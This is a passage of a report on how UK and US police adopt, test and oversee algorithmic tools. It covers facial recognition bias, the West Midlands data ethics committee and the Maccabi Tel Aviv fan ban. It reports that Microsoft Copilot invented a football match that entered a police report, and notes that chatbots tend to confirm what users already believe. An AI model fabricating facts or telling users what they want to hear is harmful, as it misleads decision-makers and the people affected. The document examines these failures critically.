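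| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman was about 100 times as likely to produce a false match as a search for a white woman. That ratio is imprecise because the rate for white women is based on very few errors. At 0.70 the ratio falls to about five, but the gap in percentage points is far larger. A manager who looked only at the ratio might think that lowering the threshold made the software fairer.

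Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated the false positives, but there was then a different inequality, because the software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. A false match puts someone whose custody photograph is in the database at risk, and that person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search image.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces then complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month. According to NPCC documents, the higher threshold had cut the proportion of searches with potential matches from 56% to 14%.

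At 25,000 searches a month, that would reduce the number with a potential match from 14,000 to 3,500. Both figures include wrong matches, so not all of the lost matches would have helped detectives. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the right matches. Real CCTV pictures are often much worse than the volunteers' photographs, so forces would have lost more than that, and some of those leads may have been to dangerous people. To decide whether the change was worth it, the NPCC needed to know how many of the lost leads had pointed to the right person.

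The Home Office and the NPCC would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. According to the Home Office's summary, the software at its operational setting would find the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold was probably about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large. The Home Office described the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

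The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias more than a year after police chiefs did. It issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) the day after the Home Office published the results. In the statement, the deputy commissioner said that the ICO had learned of the bias only the previous week, and called this disappointing given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, the national association of police and crime commissioners, said that the technology had gone into use without adequate safeguards. It knew of no one who had suffered as a result, but attributed this to luck.

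Responsibility was split so that each body could easily rely on another. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025), minister Sarah Jones called the Home Office the "provider" and the forces the "users", and said that the test was meant to help forces assure themselves that they were meeting their equality duty. Under *Bridges*, a chief constable cannot delegate that duty. But chief constables had not individually chosen the algorithm, and few forces could have assembled 30,000 custody photographs of Black women to test it.

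The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm, which an independent test had found could run without significant differences between groups. Meanwhile, it relied on people to catch the errors. A trained operator checks each result and passes likely matches to an investigating officer, who must look for other evidence. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces were using the system.

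The inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators still did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. Some had made too few enquiries before acting, and some users had submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The College trains everyone who uses the PND, but an investigator can receive a match without having run the search. Managers had therefore relied on a safeguard that depended partly on people who may not have had the training.

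### Forces that did get their tools tested

Some managers have obtained the evidence they needed. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police commissioned tests of their own facial recognition software, and Science and Technology in Policing, a police research site, reports that these identified settings with no statistically significant differences between groups. The PND test then used the Metropolitan Police's collection of volunteers' pictures, and Essex's laboratory test reused footage from the earlier work. Forces can therefore share much of the cost of testing, though they would also share any flaw in the material. The developers of Hampshire and Thames Valley's domestic abuse model showed restraint by keeping it out of operational decisions while they were still working on it.

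Essex is the most instructive case because its two tests seemed to disagree. The first was the Cambridge study of racial bias that led the force to pause its cameras. Wilding and Booth describe how 188 actors walked past the cameras in Chelmsford, and the system recognised about half of those on the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's results, which came three months later, also showed the software recognising Black men most often, but this time the difference was not statistically significant.

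These results are compatible because a difference can be real without reaching significance in a particular test, and the two tests used different people and conditions. A manager needs to know this to avoid picking the more convenient report. Essex asked Taylor to help interpret the two reports together. He advised against a threshold above 55 or, except in exceptional circumstances, below 50, and the force chose 55.

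Taylor also considered a threshold of 51. According to the force, this would have increased identifications by 1.7% and "the proportion of false alarms by .23%", which he thought was not necessarily worthwhile. It is unclear whether the second figure is in percentage points, which anyone choosing a threshold from these figures would need to know. If it is, the change would add 23 false alerts for every 10,000 people scanned, when the national limit is fewer than ten. If it means 0.23% more false alerts than before, the change would barely increase them.

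Essex's public summary is also more reassuring than the evidence when it says that neither study found the software disproportionately likely to misidentify people. Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, though only a quarter of the participants were, and that the researchers thought this unlikely to be due to chance alone. By a simple calculation, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time by chance. Six errors are too few to settle whether the software is biased, but they are a reason to keep checking.

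Essex Police deserves credit for commissioning the tests, stopping its use of the cameras when the first test went badly, and publishing its reasoning. But it had used them regularly for about a year, from August 2024, before it stopped. The supplier has since changed the software, so the force also needs to establish that the results still apply to the new version.

### What managers have and what they lack

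Managers have far more data than an individual officer does, and a good contract can also give them access to the product. They still lack reliable outcome data for people the police have acted on, and sometimes lack the basic records needed to compare groups.

Local managers can hire people to test a tool, but they also need someone on staff who can tell whether the test measures the right thing. Essex had to ask the chief scientific adviser, who cannot do this for every tool in 43 forces. Managers can make time for testing by delaying a launch, as Hampshire and Thames Valley did. That is harder once detectives depend on the tool, as the NPCC found when it raised the PND threshold.

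Money for maintenance may be the hardest of the four to secure. A university or the Home Office may pay for an initial evaluation, but a force that keeps its tool must fund yearly retesting from the budget that also pays its officers.

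## Can an ethics committee supply the missing scrutiny?

A police force that cannot afford to retest its tools every year can still ask outsiders to question them free of charge. In 2019, the West Midlands police and crime commissioner (PCC) set up a data ethics committee to do this. It was the first specialist committee of its kind in UK policing, and it publishes most of its papers and minutes.

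### How a proposal goes through the West Midlands committee

Most proposals come from the force's Data Analytics Lab, an in-house team of data scientists. The lab sends members a briefing paper before each quarterly meeting, then presents the project and answers questions, sometimes alongside the senior officer responsible for it. Members then agree their advice in private. According to Oswald and colleagues, members can advise the force to approve the project, approve it with minor or major amendments, or reject it. They can also ask for more information or advise whether to continue a project that is already in use.

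Members of the West Midlands Data Ethics Committee are unpaid. Those who signed its *‘A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation’: Response to Consultation* (2023) included a professor of econometrics, a criminal defence solicitor, a social worker, a manager from Essex Police and Pete Fussey, who co-wrote the study of London's facial recognition trials. The assistant police and crime commissioner also signed, so the committee did not consist entirely of outsiders.

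The chief constable decides whether a project goes ahead. Under West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Terms of Reference as at 1 April 2019* (2019), the PCC must also consent if the project is not "purely operational", and the two of them decide in advance which projects are purely operational. According to the committee's 2023 letter, the chief constable and the PCC have promised to take its recommendations into account and to respond publicly if they disagree. The committee has no budget or powers of its own, so its leverage comes mainly from that promise. The PCC's staff organise its meetings.

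The 2019 terms also limited the committee to the lab's work, though it has considered some national projects. The force could have bought a tool from a supplier without the committee seeing it, as long as the lab was not involved. This was a large gap, since about half of the known AI tools in criminal justice are commercial.

West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee* (2024), the minutes of a meeting that June, includes an early-stage proposal from the lab to find out which questions call handlers should ask when someone reports a crime. According to West Midlands PCC's *Briefing Note Crime Desk Project Question Set Final* (2024), only 8.45% of the crimes recorded in 2023/24 had a "positive outcome", meaning a criminal justice sanction or a diversion scheme. One member asked why an offender's death counted as positive for the victim, and the lab explained that in such cases the police had identified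 the offender but could not charge them. The chair asked whether anyone could show that a question in the first call had caused a particular outcome. Another member pointed out that some questions might work better for some groups than for others. The lab could still use these comments because it had not yet built anything.

### What the committee has changed

Oswald and colleagues examined the committee's influence in 2024. They interviewed ten of its members, six people from the lab and the police, and ten community representatives. They also read the minutes and inspected two of the lab's tools. Marion Oswald has chaired the committee since it began, and her co-author Claire Paterson-Young is a member, so they were partly assessing their own work. The PCC's office also helped recruit the interviewees. The researchers anonymised the interviews and reported plenty of criticism, but their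 favourable findings are more convincing where documents support them.

In the best-supported example, members objected to the use of records of stops and searches that had found nothing in the force's reoffending model. The police stop some groups much more often than others, so these records could make people in those groups look riskier without any evidence of a crime. The lab removed the records, as its briefing papers confirm. A police interviewee said that removing contested data had not made the model less accurate.

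The committee also asked whether the model's remaining inputs could indirectly reveal someone's ethnicity. The lab tested this and said the inputs could not. The test was useful, but it doesn't replace a comparison of error rates between groups, because the model could still make more mistakes about one group if, for example, police records of that group's offending were less complete.

Some of the committee's influence comes before it sees a proposal. A lab member described telling colleagues that the lab was not prepared to defend certain ideas to the committee. One police interviewee complained that staff were leaving finished products unused because they were waiting for permission from the committee, which has no power to give it.

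Other claims of influence are harder to confirm. One member credited the committee with limiting the reoffending model to people the police had charged. But the papers suggest the model had never included people who were only suspects, so the committee may just have endorsed the lab's own choice. Oswald and colleagues recommended that the force keep a record, public where possible, of what it did with each piece of advice.

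### What members could not see

Members often did not know what the police would do with a tool's results. The minutes for July 2021 record a complaint that it was "really hard" to consider a model's ethical impact without knowing how the force would use it. The data scientists presenting the model could not always help, because they did not control what officers did with it. In West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024), the chair was still asking whether a senior officer would attend future meetings, and two chief superintendents came in June.

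Some police interviewees thought that committee members asked too much about the use of tools. One recalled members questioning whether the police should use drones at all when they discussed a model involving drones. The interviewee thought the chief constable had already decided that, and the committee's job was to advise on how to do it. But whether to use a tool at all is the main question in ethical scrutiny, and a committee that can't ask it can suggest improvements to a project but can't challenge its purpose.

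The force's staff did not always understand the advice either. They were not in the room when members agreed it, and sometimes it was little more than a standard category such as "Outcome C – proceed with minor amendments" (West Midlands PCC, 2023). The lab tried to work out the reasons from the minutes and occasionally got them wrong.

No rule required a project to come back to the committee once it was in use. One member saw a "tiny chance" that some projects were going ahead without anyone telling the committee, but "wouldn't want to put my house on" this not happening.

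In November 2022, the committee received the results showing the sharp fall in the reoffending model's precision. The minutes of that meeting and later ones record no comment on the fall, though they are not a full transcript and somebody may have mentioned it. Oswald and colleagues suggest that members found it difficult to assess what such changes meant. Lack of expertise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the committee had recruited people with statistical backgrounds. A volunteer reading several long papers may also overlook one bad figure in a table where the others look good.

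Even when members asked a good question, they did not always get an answer. In June 2024 the lab wanted its harm scores to include data on people whom the police suspected but had not charged. The committee had asked for an example in February 2023, and 16 months later the lab presented case studies in which the extra data would have raised someone's score earlier. A member asked how often this would happen, and the presenter said it was difficult to say because examining each case took so many resources. The case studies could show that suspect data sometimes helps, but they could not answer the main question of how many innocent people would get a higher score.

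### The Most Serious Violence model

The committee's best-known case came from the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS) rather than the lab. NDAS was a Home Office-funded project to build analytical tools that many forces could share. In November 2019 it asked the committee to consider a model called Most Serious Violence.

According to West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), the model would give a risk score to everyone already known to the police forces that supplied its data. The score estimated how likely a person was to commit their first serious violent offence with a gun or knife in the next two years. The inputs included how often a person had been a victim of crime, how often they appeared in intelligence reports and how closely they were linked to people charged with such offences. A teenager who had been robbed twice and whose cousin had been charged with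 a stabbing could therefore have received a high score without doing anything wrong.

NDAS described the model as "nearly ready for operationalisation". It argued that the effect on privacy was minimal because the police already held the data. This is a weak argument, since someone who reports a robbery does not expect the police to use the report to predict whether they will stab somebody. NDAS had asked a forensic psychologist to review the model's indicators. A technical reviewer from outside the project had also checked the model, but as part of the delivery partner's routine quality assurance. NDAS was still exploring options for an independent evaluation.

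A police interviewee told Oswald and colleagues that NDAS had offered "a fifty four percent prediction" that a named person would commit an offence with a gun or knife within two years. Committee members repeatedly replied that this was not good enough. If 54% was the model's precision, 46 of every 100 people it flagged would not have been charged with such an offence, and the police might have visited their homes anyway.

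Committee members could also have objected that 54% was suspiciously high for such a rare offence. The briefing note mentioned training data with a split of 90% to 10%, which presumably means that one person in ten had committed such an offence. Suppose a model catches half of future offenders, and 54% of its flags are correct when one person in ten is a future offender. If the real share is one in a hundred, only about 10% of the same model's flags will be correct. A member who noticed the split could have asked whether the test data had the same mix.

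The 54% figure was wrong because of a coding error. The same interviewee said the true figure was "much, much less". A committee that reads descriptions of a model has little chance of finding such an error. Somebody has to examine the code or rebuild the results from the original data, as an independent evaluator might have done.

In the meantime, a committee member had also urged NDAS to start engaging with the public (West Midlands PCC, *26032020 EC Responses and Advice*, 2020). NDAS agreed that it needed to, especially for this model, but suspected this would have to wait until the Covid-19 crisis eased. So a model that NDAS had called nearly ready four months earlier still had no public engagement strategy.

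One member recalled the committee asking for the whole project to be cancelled because it was so inaccurate. West Midlands PCC's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2022) listed the model as paused by November 2021. The police interviewee said the police had shelved it partly because of the committee, and Oswald and colleagues reached the same conclusion. The coding error presumably mattered too, since it removed the main reason for having the model.

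The committee therefore helped to stop a bad tool, but it did so by rejecting a figure that was wrong. If the same error had produced 85%, members might well have been satisfied.

### Do committees see tools too late?

Zilka and colleagues thought that committees often see projects too late and so feel pressure to approve them. The Most Serious Violence model supports the first part of that argument, because NDAS had spent more than seven months on a proof of concept before the committee saw it. But the committee still resisted, and the force shelved the model.

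The West Midlands committee also sees some projects much earlier, such as the one about call handlers. It may help that the lab builds its own tools, because dropping one wastes staff time but doesn't break a contract. In West Midlands PCC's *01072020 EC Minutes and Advice* (2020), members commended the lab for abandoning a different project that had proved unreliable.

A newer panel in Bedfordshire gives the objection more support. The county's PCC began recruiting for it in October 2025, about a month after the force started using live facial recognition. According to minutes from Bedfordshire PCC, the panel considered the cameras in April 2026. By then, police had deployed them 39 times and made 771,630 facial scans. The force reported 121 correct alerts and no false ones. Members said they did not have enough documents to evaluate the technology. At their next meeting they arranged for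 a formal submission in October 2026, 13 months after the first deployment, and the force carried on using the cameras in the meantime.

At that next meeting the panel also supported the "continued deployment" of another tool, provided the force supplied some missing assurances. Its advice may have been sound, but a panel that recommends against a tool already in use is asking officers to give it up, and the dispute over the Police National Database's threshold showed how hard that kind of change can be.

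### Should a committee have a veto?

The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, which sent observers to a West Midlands meeting in 2021, wanted ethics committees to have a stronger role. The government rejected statutory ethics groups with the power to veto a technology "because they would not be democratically elected", according to a summary of its response quoted by Ludford (2022), a Liberal Democrat peer, in *Technology Rules*. Speaking in a debate on the committee's report, Ludford called the government's reasons for rejecting this and other proposals "remarkably weak".

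The government had a point, because whoever makes a decision should have to answer for it. If volunteers blocked a tool that might have prevented a murder, the public would have no obvious way to hold them to account. But chief constables, who make these decisions now, are not elected either. An elected PCC can remove them, though the government plans to abolish PCCs. Parliament gives binding powers to many unelected bodies, including courts and regulators, and could define an ethics group's powers in the same way.

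A more practical objection is that a veto would give a committee more power but no more information. A veto would not have helped the West Midlands committee find the coding error in the Most Serious Violence model, and the committee left no record of noticing the fall in the reoffending model's precision. A committee with a veto would also have to decide what to do when a force said that it needed a useful tool urgently and that the evidence would come later.

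A committee could instead have the right to see evidence before a force launches a tool. For example, the law could forbid a force from using a new tool until a committee had received the validation results and published its advice. The chief constable could still reject the advice, but could no longer launch the tool first and supply the documents a year later.

Oakland, in California, has a similar arrangement. A volunteer privacy commission reviews surveillance technology that city departments, including the police, want to use, and recommends whether to accept it. The elected city council then decides. This avoids giving an unelected group the final say, although councillors may know no more about error rates than a chief constable does.

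The British government now seems less opposed to giving unelected bodies a role. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it announced an independent watchdog to oversee police use of current and future technologies.

### New panels and the loss of their hosts

The West Midlands committee is now the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel and has new terms of reference. *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes several changes that followed the panel's advice. The force was introducing a chatbot to handle calls to 101, the police non-emergency number. After panel members raised concerns, the force decided to tell callers that they were not speaking to a real person. It also let callers bypass the chatbot, partly because members were worried about language barriers and calls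 that should have gone to 999.

The panel was more cautious about an algorithm that estimates whether people involved in past stalking cases, as perpetrators or victims, will go on to commit or suffer serious harm. Members worried about high numbers of false positives and false negatives, and asked to see the project again after further development. They also worried that the police might use software that searches video for particular objects for general surveillance, and suggested limiting its use to serious crimes. The panel says its concerns contributed to the policy on the software's use.

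These changes are sensible, but the annual report is the panel's own account of its success. It gives examples rather than the full record that Oswald and colleagues recommended, so readers cannot tell how often the force rejected the panel's advice. It also says the chatbot helped make West Midlands one of the best forces at answering calls, but gives no figures.

Other areas have followed. In August 2026, Cambridgeshire PCC advertised for experts in AI, law, ethics, information security and safeguarding to join the county's first AI ethics panel. Elworthy (2026) reported on the panel that November in *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI*. Darryl Preston, the commissioner behind the panel, had told the Lords in 2021 that the police were not always an intelligent customer. The panel is advisory, and Preston's office will record its feedback and monitor any actions.

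But the government plans to abolish the post of police and crime commissioner (PCC), which Preston holds, from 2028. The panels in the West Midlands, Bedfordshire and Cambridgeshire all depend on their commissioner's office. Bedfordshire's would be affected most, because it makes its recommendations to the PCC rather than to the chief constable. If nobody takes over the commissioner's role in the panel, it will have no staff and nobody to receive its recommendations.

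The West Midlands committee nearly changed host in 2024, when its PCC's office was due to merge with the mayor's. The PCC stopped the merger by winning a judicial review. A mayor or a local board could take over a panel, but might have less interest in it. The force could also run the panel itself, though members might then find it harder to criticise the chief constable.

Essex's committee depends less on one politician. It belongs to a partnership between the police, the county council and the University of Essex, according to *Data, AI and Digital Ethics Committee Draft Revised Terms of Reference* (Essex Centre for Data Analytics, 2026). Abolishing PCCs would not remove any of these partners, although the police are still one of them.

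Whoever takes over the commissioners' work will need advice of this kind. Sampson (2026) argues in *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards* that the more the police can do with biometric technology, the more they will have to assure the public about what they are not doing with it.

### What volunteers have to work with

A committee sees only what the police choose to show it. In April 2026 the chair of the Bedfordshire panel asked for evidence that the force had carried out its legal checks and impact assessments. An official replied that some documents were too sensitive to share with unvetted members. The panel agreed to accept written confirmation that the force had completed the checks. Such confirmation can show that an assessment exists, but not that it is adequate. South Wales Police, for example, had a data protection assessment for its facial recognition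 cameras, but the Court of Appeal found it defective.

The Bedfordshire panel scores each tool against nine criteria. At the April meeting it gave one system a 5 for fairness, its highest score that day, although the chair had noted that the panel had no documents on bias testing. The force answered members' questions, but its answers are not public. At the next meeting the panel made its fairness score conditional on receiving a summary of the force's bias tests.

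Expertise is the main strength of these committees. Few police forces could afford to employ a professor of econometrics, a human rights expert and a defence solicitor to review their software. But the West Midlands committee relies heavily on a few members for technical questions. In its early years, attempts to explain data science to the others did not work very well, so it recruited more specialists. One member said they therefore no longer needed to understand some of the technical material. The other members may not notice a problem if the specialists overlook it or are absent from a meeting.

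The committee is weaker in its knowledge of the communities most affected by policing. Some community representatives told Oswald and colleagues that they feared being sidelined because they lacked technical knowledge. Other interviewees thought the representatives' experience was exactly what the committee needed. A person who has been stopped repeatedly can explain the harm a false flag does, which error rates don't measure.

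The committee's membership is fairly stable. At least ten of the 12 people who signed its letter in June 2023 were still members a year later. Police staff change jobs more often, and one member complained that they tended to leave just as they had learned what they were doing. So the volunteers may remember a project's history better than the officers presenting it.

The committee's time is much scarcer. The June 2024 agenda allowed half an hour each for three of the projects, and several projects, including the reoffending one, had come back from earlier meetings. Suppose each quarterly meeting has room for four projects, or 16 a year. If the lab brings five new projects a year and each needs two visits before launch, they take ten places and leave six. Reviewing every tool in use once a year would fill the agenda once there were six tools. Members want live projects to return, but the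 committee would soon have to meet more often or look at fewer new projects.

More meetings would mean more unpaid work for members, who already have to read technical papers beforehand. Training would take more time. NHS research ethics committees expect members to do five hours of training a year, whereas one West Midlands member could remember only a couple of sessions.

The committee has no money to commission research. When the lab could not say how often suspect data would help, the committee could only ask again. In its 2023 letter, it told the government that any national version must be "appropriately resourced". With even a small budget, the committee could, for example, pay a statistician for two days to check a tool's results before each meeting. A statistician would probably have noticed that most of the reoffending model's flags were wrong.

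## Who answers when a wrong output gets through?

When officers, managers and a committee all miss an error, somebody still has to explain it. Three accounts of how organisations distribute blame differ on who that will be.

### Three accounts of blame

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes a stronger version of the problem, in which a group is responsible but nobody can divide the responsibility among its members. If police software works like this, a force will apologise for a mistake but no individual will face any consequences.

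The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents such as the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, and used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. That person shields the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact. By this account, the officer nearest to a wrong output gets the blame, while the supplier and the managers who bought the tool escape it.

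The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, makes a similar complaint about Axon, whose Draft One software writes police reports. The ACLU argues that busy officers will not check every draft properly, and that Axon is "throwing the burden on officers should anything go wrong". Axon can insert nonsense into drafts to make officers read them, but the group says such safeguards often go unused.

Adensamer and colleagues focus more on what happens before an error. When an employer introduces decision support, staff who used to judge cases themselves have to judge a system's suggestions instead, usually faster and often without the training to do so. The managers who chose the system and the developers who built it gain power, but the staff remain responsible for the results. The researchers object that "responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making". They also describe a "responsibility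 vacuum", in which it is unclear who is responsible for a decision because nobody settled the question beforehand. If they are right, people who had no say over the tool will often be blamed when it fails, and sometimes nobody will be held responsible.

They also cite contrary evidence from a laboratory study, which implies that people can shift blame more easily when they delegate a task to a machine than to another person.

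### The match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no away supporters in the ground. West Midlands Police had recommended the exclusion to the local safety advisory group, which the city council convenes to advise on event safety. In a report to that group, the force mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham on 9 November 2023 that did not take place.

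Sir Andy Cooke, then head of the police inspectorate, examined the force's evidence at the Home Secretary's request. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that one interviewee told inspectors the West Ham match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The order of events does not support the conclusion that a chatbot got the fans banned.

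| Date in 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 1 October | A West Midlands officer spoke to Dutch commanders about the disorder when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam in 2024 |
| 7 October | The police briefed the advisory group and said they would prefer no away fans |
| 9 October | The group's chair asked for a clearer rationale |
| 10 October | The force's gold commander, who set the strategy for policing the match, replied with a letter that contained false claims about Amsterdam |
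| 16 October | The group advised that Maccabi fans should get no tickets |
| 24 October | The group reconsidered, using a written police report that included the West Ham match |

The invented West Ham match appeared in the report of 24 October, eight days after the original decision. Cooke described eight inaccuracies in that report and traced only the match to AI. Others look like ordinary exaggeration. For example, the report said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police said that one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal, apparently by a pro-Palestinian group. Cooke attributed the force's recommendation partly to confirmation bias about the Maccabi fans. The force also had genuine reasons for concern, including intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves.

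MPs thought AI had played a somewhat larger role. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) refers to confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. The MPs understood that an AI search had supplied some of the information in the gold commander's letter of 10 October, sent before the decision. The police did not repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the group on 16 October, but Cooke thought the commanders would have had the incorrect information in mind when they made their recommendation. Copilot may therefore have contributed to the ban, but neither Cooke nor the MPs established by how much. The police had already said on 7 October that they would prefer no away fans.

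### Who checked the report

The silver commander, who turned the strategy into a plan, wrote the report of 24 October, and somebody at the most senior level of the force approved it. The force had also appointed an intelligence commander to gather and assess information for the match, but it bypassed this check. The intelligence commander took no part in preparing the report, and some of its contents never went through the force's intelligence unit.

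Anyone could have checked the football fixture in a few minutes because, unlike a reoffending score, it is a matter of public record. The advisory group did not catch the error either. The MPs thought the group should have questioned the police more firmly about the events in Amsterdam, since those were also on the public record, but concluded that such groups are not equipped to challenge the evidence they receive.

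According to the MPs, the use of Copilot was unauthorised. Managers are unlikely to have validated a tool for a use they had not approved, and a force's data ethics committee, if it has one, cannot advise on a use that nobody has reported.

### What the chief constable told MPs

Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told MPs on 1 December that the West Ham reference came from "social media scraping", and denied it came from an AI search. When they asked him again on 6 January, he replied, "We do not use AI," according to the transcript in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said an officer had found nothing in the national football policing system and had "basically googled" the last match. The committee's chair asked whether that meant Google's AI function, and Guildford said he had been told it was just a Google search. His assistant chief constable, Mike O'Hara, added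 that "AI was not used".

Six days later Guildford wrote to the committee that the reference had come from Copilot after all. The MPs accepted that he had not misled them intentionally, because nobody had told him before the hearing. But other people in the force knew by the time of the hearing, and the MPs had raised the question with him five weeks before it. They criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

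### What followed, and for whom

Cooke's findings came out on 14 January. According to Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police* (2026), the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Commons that she had no confidence in Guildford, but that any further action was a matter for the police and crime commissioner. The commissioner, Simon Foster, had written to MPs in November that "accountability and liability" for the ban rested with the advisory group. The MPs thought he had prioritised defending the chief constable over holding him to account.

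Guildford stepped down, and left with almost £60,000, as reported by Wood (2026), in *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job*. In August 2026 the police conduct watchdog, the IOPC, said it was investigating him and four others:

| Person | Level of investigation | Alleged failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guildford | Gross misconduct | Did not ensure due diligence over the report |
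| Senior officer who led the work on the report | Gross misconduct | Did not ensure that it was accurate, and may have presented some information unfairly |
| Staff member who researched the match | Gross misconduct | Took false material from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings |
| Senior officer overseeing the operation | Misconduct | Was not diligent enough, and lacked impartiality towards Maccabi fans |
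| Another senior officer | Misconduct | Oversaw the report poorly, and lacked balance in references to the fans |

These are allegations, and the IOPC has stressed that disciplinary proceedings may not follow. The IOPC also says in its statement that the report of 24 October "underpinned" the ban, but the report can only have underpinned the reconsideration.

The many-hands account fits the first few months well. The commissioner pointed to the advisory group, which had relied on the police, and the decision formally belonged to the council, which issues the stadium's safety certificate. But the IOPC has since identified a separate alleged failure for each of five people. This took seven months and more than 600 pieces of evidence, a level of attention that few mistakes by police software will receive. The IOPC still has to decide whether any of the five has a case to answer.

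The crumple-zone account fits this case less well. As Elish might have expected, the staff member who allegedly ran the searches faces a more serious investigation than two of the senior officers. However, the chief constable faces an equally serious one and has lost his job. If the allegation is true, the staff member also had control over what happened, because they used an unauthorised tool and could easily have checked its answer.

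Managers had not imposed Copilot on reluctant staff either, so the case is a poor test of Adensamer and colleagues' argument about power. That argument applies better to an offender manager who has to use a score that headquarters bought.

### Two wrongful arrests

Angela Lipps was babysitting at home in Tennessee on 14 July 2025 when officers arrested her for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Facial recognition software had picked her out from billions of photographs taken from the internet. She spent 163 days in custody, first in Tennessee and then in Fargo, until a judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

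In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, the law professor Jeffrey Vagle (2026) reports that the police admitted "a few errors", including their reliance on a "partner agency" that had used AI. The manufacturer said its software was only one tool within a wider investigation, and that trained officers had to corroborate its results. The police chief changed the department's AI policies, but the police did not apologise to Lipps. Vagle's essay is inconsistent about whether the Fargo police or the neighbouring West Fargo police made the arrest, and it mentions no action against any individual. The case is therefore much closer to the problem of many hands than to a crumple zone.

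Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a blurred image from a shop's camera. He sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to accept clearer rules limiting how its police use the technology.

Under the settlement, Detroit officers may not arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition match, or put someone in a photo line-up without independent evidence linking them to the crime. The line-up rule matters because the software looks for people who resemble the suspect, so a witness may well pick the same wrong person and seem to confirm the match. The department must train its officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and audit every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to get an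 arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

The settlement therefore gives officers a rule they can follow and leaves training and auditing to the department. Before approving a warrant, a supervisor can also ask what connects the person to the crime apart from the match. If the police had needed a good answer before they arrested Lipps, she might never have gone to jail. But the rules do not require Detroit to measure how often the software is wrong.

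### Do officers hide behind the machine?

Vagle argues that AI can become an "accountability sink" for the police. Officers can't see how the software reached its answer, and a single confident answer discourages them from looking any further. Automation bias leads them to defer to it, and when it turns out to be wrong, the department can blame the tool. *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (Route Fifty, 2026) describes the same problem more simply: people treat the probabilities that AI systems produce as certainties.

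The Lipps case supports only part of this argument. The police could have discovered that she had been in Tennessee without understanding the software. Vagle says that basic police work would have revealed the mistake, so the algorithm's secrecy does not explain why the police failed to do that work. He also writes that the arrest was based entirely on the software's error, although he said earlier that it was unclear how much corroboration the police had done. If they did look for other evidence and misread it, deference to the software would be only part of the explanation.

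His evidence that people defer to machines comes largely from airline cockpits and other settings outside policing, and the Dutch officers in the experiment described earlier were more selective.

In Birmingham, the force spent weeks denying that it had used a chatbot, so it was not blaming the machine at first. A better explanation for that case, from Vagle's essay, is that chatbots tend to confirm what their users already believe. Cooke found that the force was prone to confirmation bias, and a chatbot asked for examples of trouble at Maccabi matches may well supply some. But Cooke does not quote what the staff member typed, so this is a guess.

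### Would one named person solve the problem?

One option is for each force to name a single senior person who answers for its use of AI. The public would then know whom to ask. Adensamer and colleagues also cite research in which people who felt accountable for their decisions examined them more thoroughly and were less prone to automation bias.

But West Midlands Police already had such a person. Guildford answered for everything the force did, and he lost his job as a result. Being accountable had not helped him find the error, or even learn about Copilot before he told MPs that the force did not use AI.

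Dennis Thompson also doubted this solution. He thought it was better to ask what each official had personally contributed than to blame whoever was at the top, or everyone together. The IOPC is now doing roughly that, but this kind of investigation starts only after the harm has happened.

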